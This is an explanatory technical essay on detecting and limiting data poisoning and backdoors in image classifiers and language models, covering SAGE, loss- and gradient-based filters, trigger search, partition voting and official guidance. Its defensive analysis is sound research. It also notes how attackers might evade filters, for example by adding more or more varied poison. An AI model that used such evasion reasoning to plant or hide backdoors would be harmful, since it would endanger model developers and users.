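A few poisoned examples confirmed by an expert can give a filter more information. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested this idea mainly on clean-label poison, which consists of slightly altered images with correct labels. In a study they cite, 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed more than 86 percent of this type of poison. Such mistakes also undermine filters that rely on a supposedly clean reference set. One such filter performed worse than random selection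 when its 100 reference images included a single poisoned one.

SAGE needs just 22 verified images for CIFAR-10, two clean ones for each of the ten labels and two poisoned ones. The researchers first train a separate network on another dataset, CIFAR-100, to place similar pictures close together. For each unverified image $i$, the program then calculates

$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}},$$

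where $s_{ij}$ is its similarity to verified image $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 if that image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The number $\tau$ controls how strongly the closest matches dominate. If $\tau$ is 10 and an image has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to the two poisoned examples and 0.5 to each clean one, its score is about 0.79. SAGE removes images that score at least 0.5.

Han and colleagues put 500 poisoned images into CIFAR-10 to make a model misclassify one chosen picture. In each of nine settings, SAGE found at least 480 of them on average, and the attacks then succeeded in at most 5 percent of trials. Between 35 and 51 percent of the images it removed were clean, but it never removed more than 2 percent of the dataset. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 labels, SAGE found only 126 of 250 poisoned images. Removing them still reduced the attack's success rate from 30 to 10 percent, perhaps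 because the attack needed most of its poisoned images.

Backdoors were harder to remove. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 after each defence, with 1 percent of the training images poisoned.

| Defence | Narcissus | Wicked-BadNets | Wicked-Blended | Wicked-SIG | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 89.7% | 93.8% | 93.7% | 94.5–95.2% |
| Activation clustering | 4.3% | 89.2% | 93.8% | 93.8% | 90.2–94.7% |
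| SPECTRE | 12.4% | 89.6% | 56.1% | 76.1% | 90.5–94.3% |
| FLARE | 4.5% | 7.0% | 10.2% | 7.2% | 45.9–55.1% |
| SAGE | 13.1% | 27.2% | 46.2% | 34.0% | 92.8–94.9% |

Activation clustering splits each label's examples into two groups according to a late layer's output and removes the smaller group. SPECTRE refines the spectral method. Both worked well against Narcissus, which optimises its trigger, but had almost no effect on Wicked-BadNets, which uses a simple trigger on carefully selected images. FLARE stopped all four attacks by removing so much data that the model lost about half its accuracy.

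SAGE did best overall, but it depends on somebody finding the first two poisoned images, and on the rest resembling them. An attacker could make the images more varied, though this might make each one less effective. Han and colleagues did not test such an attack. SAGE also needs clean examples that cover all the labels evenly. When the researchers picked them at random, SAGE removed roughly eight to ten times as many clean images.

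Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that some poison in language models' fine-tuning data can survive every data-level defence they tried, and that audits of the finished model detected it only some of the time.

### False alarms in a billion documents

Even a very accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when poison is rare. Suppose a dataset has one billion documents, of which 250 are poisoned. A filter finds all 250 but also flags 0.1 percent of clean documents by mistake. It flags about one million clean documents, so only one in 4,000 of its alarms is correct. If $\pi$ is the share of poisoned documents, $r$ the share of them that the filter catches and $f$ its false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

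$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}.$$

The false-alarm rate would have to be about one in four million for half the alarms to be correct. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need more than eight years to check the million flagged documents at one minute each.

Deleting everything the filter flags could do more harm than losing a random 0.1 percent of the data, which would hardly affect the model. False alarms are rarely random. A filter that looks for unusual text is more likely to delete rare languages, dialects and specialist writing, and the loss could be serious for people who depend on them.

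A filter can prevent a backdoor without catching every poisoned document. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, 250 poisoned documents planted the backdoor but 100 did not, so removing 60 percent of the 250 would probably have prevented it. An attacker who expected this could write 625 documents so that 250 remained after filtering.

Image datasets pose the same problem of scale. The DataComp project starts from 12.8 billion candidate pairs of images and captions, according to *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026). A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent would wrongly flag about 12.8 million of them. Gupta and Passerone tested their own detectors, which screen images before training, on 176,200 images and three types of attack. That is enough images to measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, but too few to measure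 a rate of one in four million.

### Loss and gradients during training

The training program already computes a loss for each example, so a developer can record how quickly it falls. In 2021, Li and colleagues reported that image models learn backdoored examples much faster than clean ones, and based a defence called Anti-Backdoor Learning on this difference. A possible reason, based on the simplified classifier used earlier to explain BadNets, is that every poisoned example pushes the trigger's weight in the same direction, whereas the other weights have to fit thousands of different pictures.

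Early in training, Anti-Backdoor Learning tries to hold each example's loss near a threshold such as 0.5. If the loss is above the threshold, the program lowers it as usual. If the loss falls below, the program pushes it back up. Clean examples stay near the threshold, but the model learns the trigger so quickly that the loss on poisoned examples drops well below it. The program then isolates the 1 percent of examples with the lowest loss and later minimises

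$$\sum_{\text{other examples}} L\;-\sum_{\text{isolated examples}} L.$$

The minus sign makes the model unlearn the isolated examples. Even if 10 percent of the data is poisoned, isolating 1 percent can be enough, because all the poisoned examples share the same trigger. Li and colleagues tested ten attacks and reported that the resulting models performed about as well as models trained on clean data. If the dataset contains no poison, however, the isolated examples are the clean ones that are easiest to learn, and unlearning them can only harm the model.

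This method is hard to apply to language model pretraining. Li and colleagues' image models saw each example many times, so the program could track the loss on each one. A language model may see each document only once, which gives a single value instead of a curve. The backdoor in Souly and colleagues' 250-document experiment also did not form unusually early. A single loss value could still have flagged those documents, because they contained random tokens, which are very hard to predict. It would be much less likely to flag the ordinary-looking technical notes that Hu and colleagues used.

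Han and colleagues also tested confusion training, which adds clean images with random wrong labels to the suspect data. The wrong labels make it hard for the model to learn what ordinary pictures show, but the trigger still predicts the attacker's label, so the examples that the model continues to fit are suspicious. The method reduced the success rate of the Narcissus attack to 9.9 percent, but Wicked-BadNets still worked 80.7 percent of the time.

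Developers can also track gradients, which indicate how each example would change the parameters. EPIC, a method from 2022, groups examples by their gradients during training and drops isolated ones. In Han and colleagues' tests on models trained from scratch, EPIC dropped about 40 percent of CIFAR-10 but found fewer than 60 of the 500 poisoned images on average. The attack's success rate fell from 75–100 percent to 5–10 percent, and clean accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points.

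Gradients take far more storage than losses. A full gradient has one number per parameter, so at two bytes per number, a gradient for a model with 13 billion parameters takes 26 gigabytes. Storing one for each of a billion documents would take 26 billion gigabytes. Developers of large models would have to track only a small part of each gradient, such as the part for the last layer, and could miss poison that affects other parts of the model.

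### Checkpoint tests

A developer can also run the same tests on every checkpoint. Suppose a run has 100 evenly spaced checkpoints and accuracy on medical questions falls sharply between the 41st and 42nd. The cause may lie in the 1 percent of the data that the model saw in between, so the developer can search that data first, remove any suspicious documents and resume training from the 41st checkpoint.

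Checkpoint testing works best if the attacker's documents arrive close together. If 250 documents are spread evenly over the run, only two or three fall between consecutive checkpoints, and a backdoor that appears at the 60th checkpoint depends on poison from all the earlier intervals. The developer would also have to include the trigger in the tests, so the tests are unlikely to discover a backdoor, though they can show when a known one appeared.

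### Trigger search in finished models

A customer who has only the finished model can try to reconstruct the trigger. For an image classifier, a common method takes each label $t$ in turn and searches for a small patch that makes the model give that label to almost any picture:

$$\min_{m,p}\;\sum_x L\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot p),\,t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1.$$

Here $p$ is a pattern, $m$ is a mask that specifies how much of each pixel the pattern covers, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The last term penalises large masks. Suppose the patch must cover 30 percent of the picture to turn any sign into a warning and 35 percent to turn it into a stop sign, but only 2 percent to turn it into a speed limit. The much smaller patch for the speed limit suggests a backdoor.

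Text is harder to search for triggers. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion possible three-token triggers, and testing a million per second would take about four years. Search programs can use gradients to avoid testing them all. But the developer of a language model also does not know which response to look for, because the model can write almost anything, rather than choosing from a short list of labels as a classifier does.

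TrojAI, the US intelligence programme mentioned earlier, found such searches more successful than statistical analysis of parameters. The programme started in 2020 and concentrated on finished models, because organisations that buy or download a model rarely see its training data. Reese and colleagues report that methods that worked on images often failed on text, and that the teams had to do substantial extra work to adapt them. Parameter analysis also worked best when the tester had other models for comparison, which a customer who receives a single, unusual model may not have.

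From 2022, the programme also tried to remove backdoors. Reese and colleagues conclude that the available methods can reduce the danger, but nobody knows how to remove a backdoor completely without damaging the model's normal performance. A customer who finds a backdoor may therefore do better to reject the model than to repair it.

### Deep Partition Aggregation

Another approach limits the damage from poisoned data without trying to identify it. In 2020, Levine and Feizi proposed Deep Partition Aggregation, which divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and combines the models' predictions by vote. Each example goes into only one part, so adding a poisoned example can change at most one model's vote.

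Suppose 100 models vote on an image, and 70 say "stop sign" while 30 say "speed limit". In the worst case, each poisoned example moves one vote from the first answer to the second and reduces the margin by two. After 19 changes, the result is 51 to 49 and "stop sign" still wins. The 20th would produce a tie. In general, if the two leading answers have $n_1$ and $n_2$ votes, the result withstands $m$ poisoned examples whenever

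$$n_1-n_2>2m.$$

To withstand 250, the margin has to be more than 500 votes. With 1,000 models, that means a vote of at least 751 to 249. Even a unanimous vote would need at least 501 models.

The guarantee holds for any kind of poison, including attacks not yet invented, but each model learns from much less data. When Levine and Feizi split CIFAR-10 among 50 models, each had 1,000 images and the vote was right about 70 percent of the time, compared with more than 90 percent for an ordinary network. Half the test images could withstand at least nine added examples. With 250 models, accuracy fell to about 56 percent and the number of added examples fell to five, because the weaker models disagreed more often. The method did much better on the MNIST digits, which are easier to learn from a few examples. Half of those test images could withstand more than 500 added examples.

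Splitting a language model's training data into 1,000 parts would make each resulting model much worse. According to the scaling formula discussed earlier, cutting the training data from 260 billion tokens to 260 million would raise the perplexity of a 13-billion-parameter model from about 8 to about 40. Voting might recover some of the lost performance, but the developer would also have to run 1,000 models for every answer.

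Splitting the data into fewer parts might help in practice without giving a useful guarantee. If 250 poisoned documents were spread evenly over ten models, each would learn from only 25, and even 100 were too few to plant the backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment. By the same formula, perplexity would rise only from about 8 to 10. An attacker could respond by writing 2,500 documents, which would take about ten times as much work.

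### Official guidance and the EU AI Act

In their guide, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend most of these measures, including provenance records, anomaly detection and sanitising the data before every training run. They acknowledge that filtering web-scale data is currently a "best-effort endeavor", and advise organisations not to use web-crawled data they cannot check properly until there are better ways to establish trust. Some of their other advice is harder to reconcile with the experiments.

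If there are only a few poisoned samples, the agencies suggest adding more clean data so that the model "forgets" them. This can work for false claims that the new data contradicts, but it did not prevent the gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' later study.

The guide also recommends combining several models, because the poison may affect only some of them. But Deep Partition Aggregation's guarantee holds only because no two models share any training data. If ten models all train on the same poisoned dataset, all ten can learn the backdoor, and then a majority vote won't block it.

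The agencies advise looking at the speed of a change to distinguish poisoning from ordinary changes in the data. They consider slow changes more likely to be natural and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack. This is reasonable for attacks that damage the whole model, but a backdoor doesn't change ordinary results, and a patient attacker can poison a spam filter by half a percent a week.

The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. Under Article 15(5), their security measures must include, where appropriate, ways to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning, model poisoning and input attacks. The article does not specify a method or detection rate, which avoids requiring something that may be impossible but leaves open how much monitoring is enough.

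These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

### The case for continuous monitoring

Each check makes an attack harder. Suppose three filters each miss 40 percent of poisoned documents, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only 6.4 percent of poisoned documents then get past all three, so an attacker who needs 250 in the dataset has to write about 3,900. In practice, filters tend to make the same mistakes, so more poison gets through. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues got past several types of defence with poison not tailored to any particular one.

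Continuous monitoring also lets a developer stop a damaged training run early, and it records evidence that nobody can reconstruct afterwards. Some of this monitoring costs little compared with training. For example, 100 checkpoints of a 13-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, take up 2.6 terabytes. Spectral filtering costs much more because it requires a complete extra training run, and people must check the flagged data for false alarms.

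Who runs the monitor matters as much as how accurate it is. If a customer outsources training, the provider computes the losses and saves the checkpoints, and a dishonest provider can falsify both unless the customer verifies the run. In federated learning, secure aggregation prevents the server from inspecting individual participants' updates. Monitoring training also reveals nothing about input attacks.

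Reese and colleagues also recommend monitoring models in use. Even if a backdoor passed every earlier check, using it exposes it, because the input must contain the trigger. If the developer logs inputs and notices the wrong answer, they can search the training data for the same trigger and use any matches as verified poison for a filter such as SAGE. By then, the attack has succeeded at least once. The log also contains everything honest users typed or uploaded, so the developer has to protect it or delete it after a time, and an attacker who waits longer than that leaves nothing to search.
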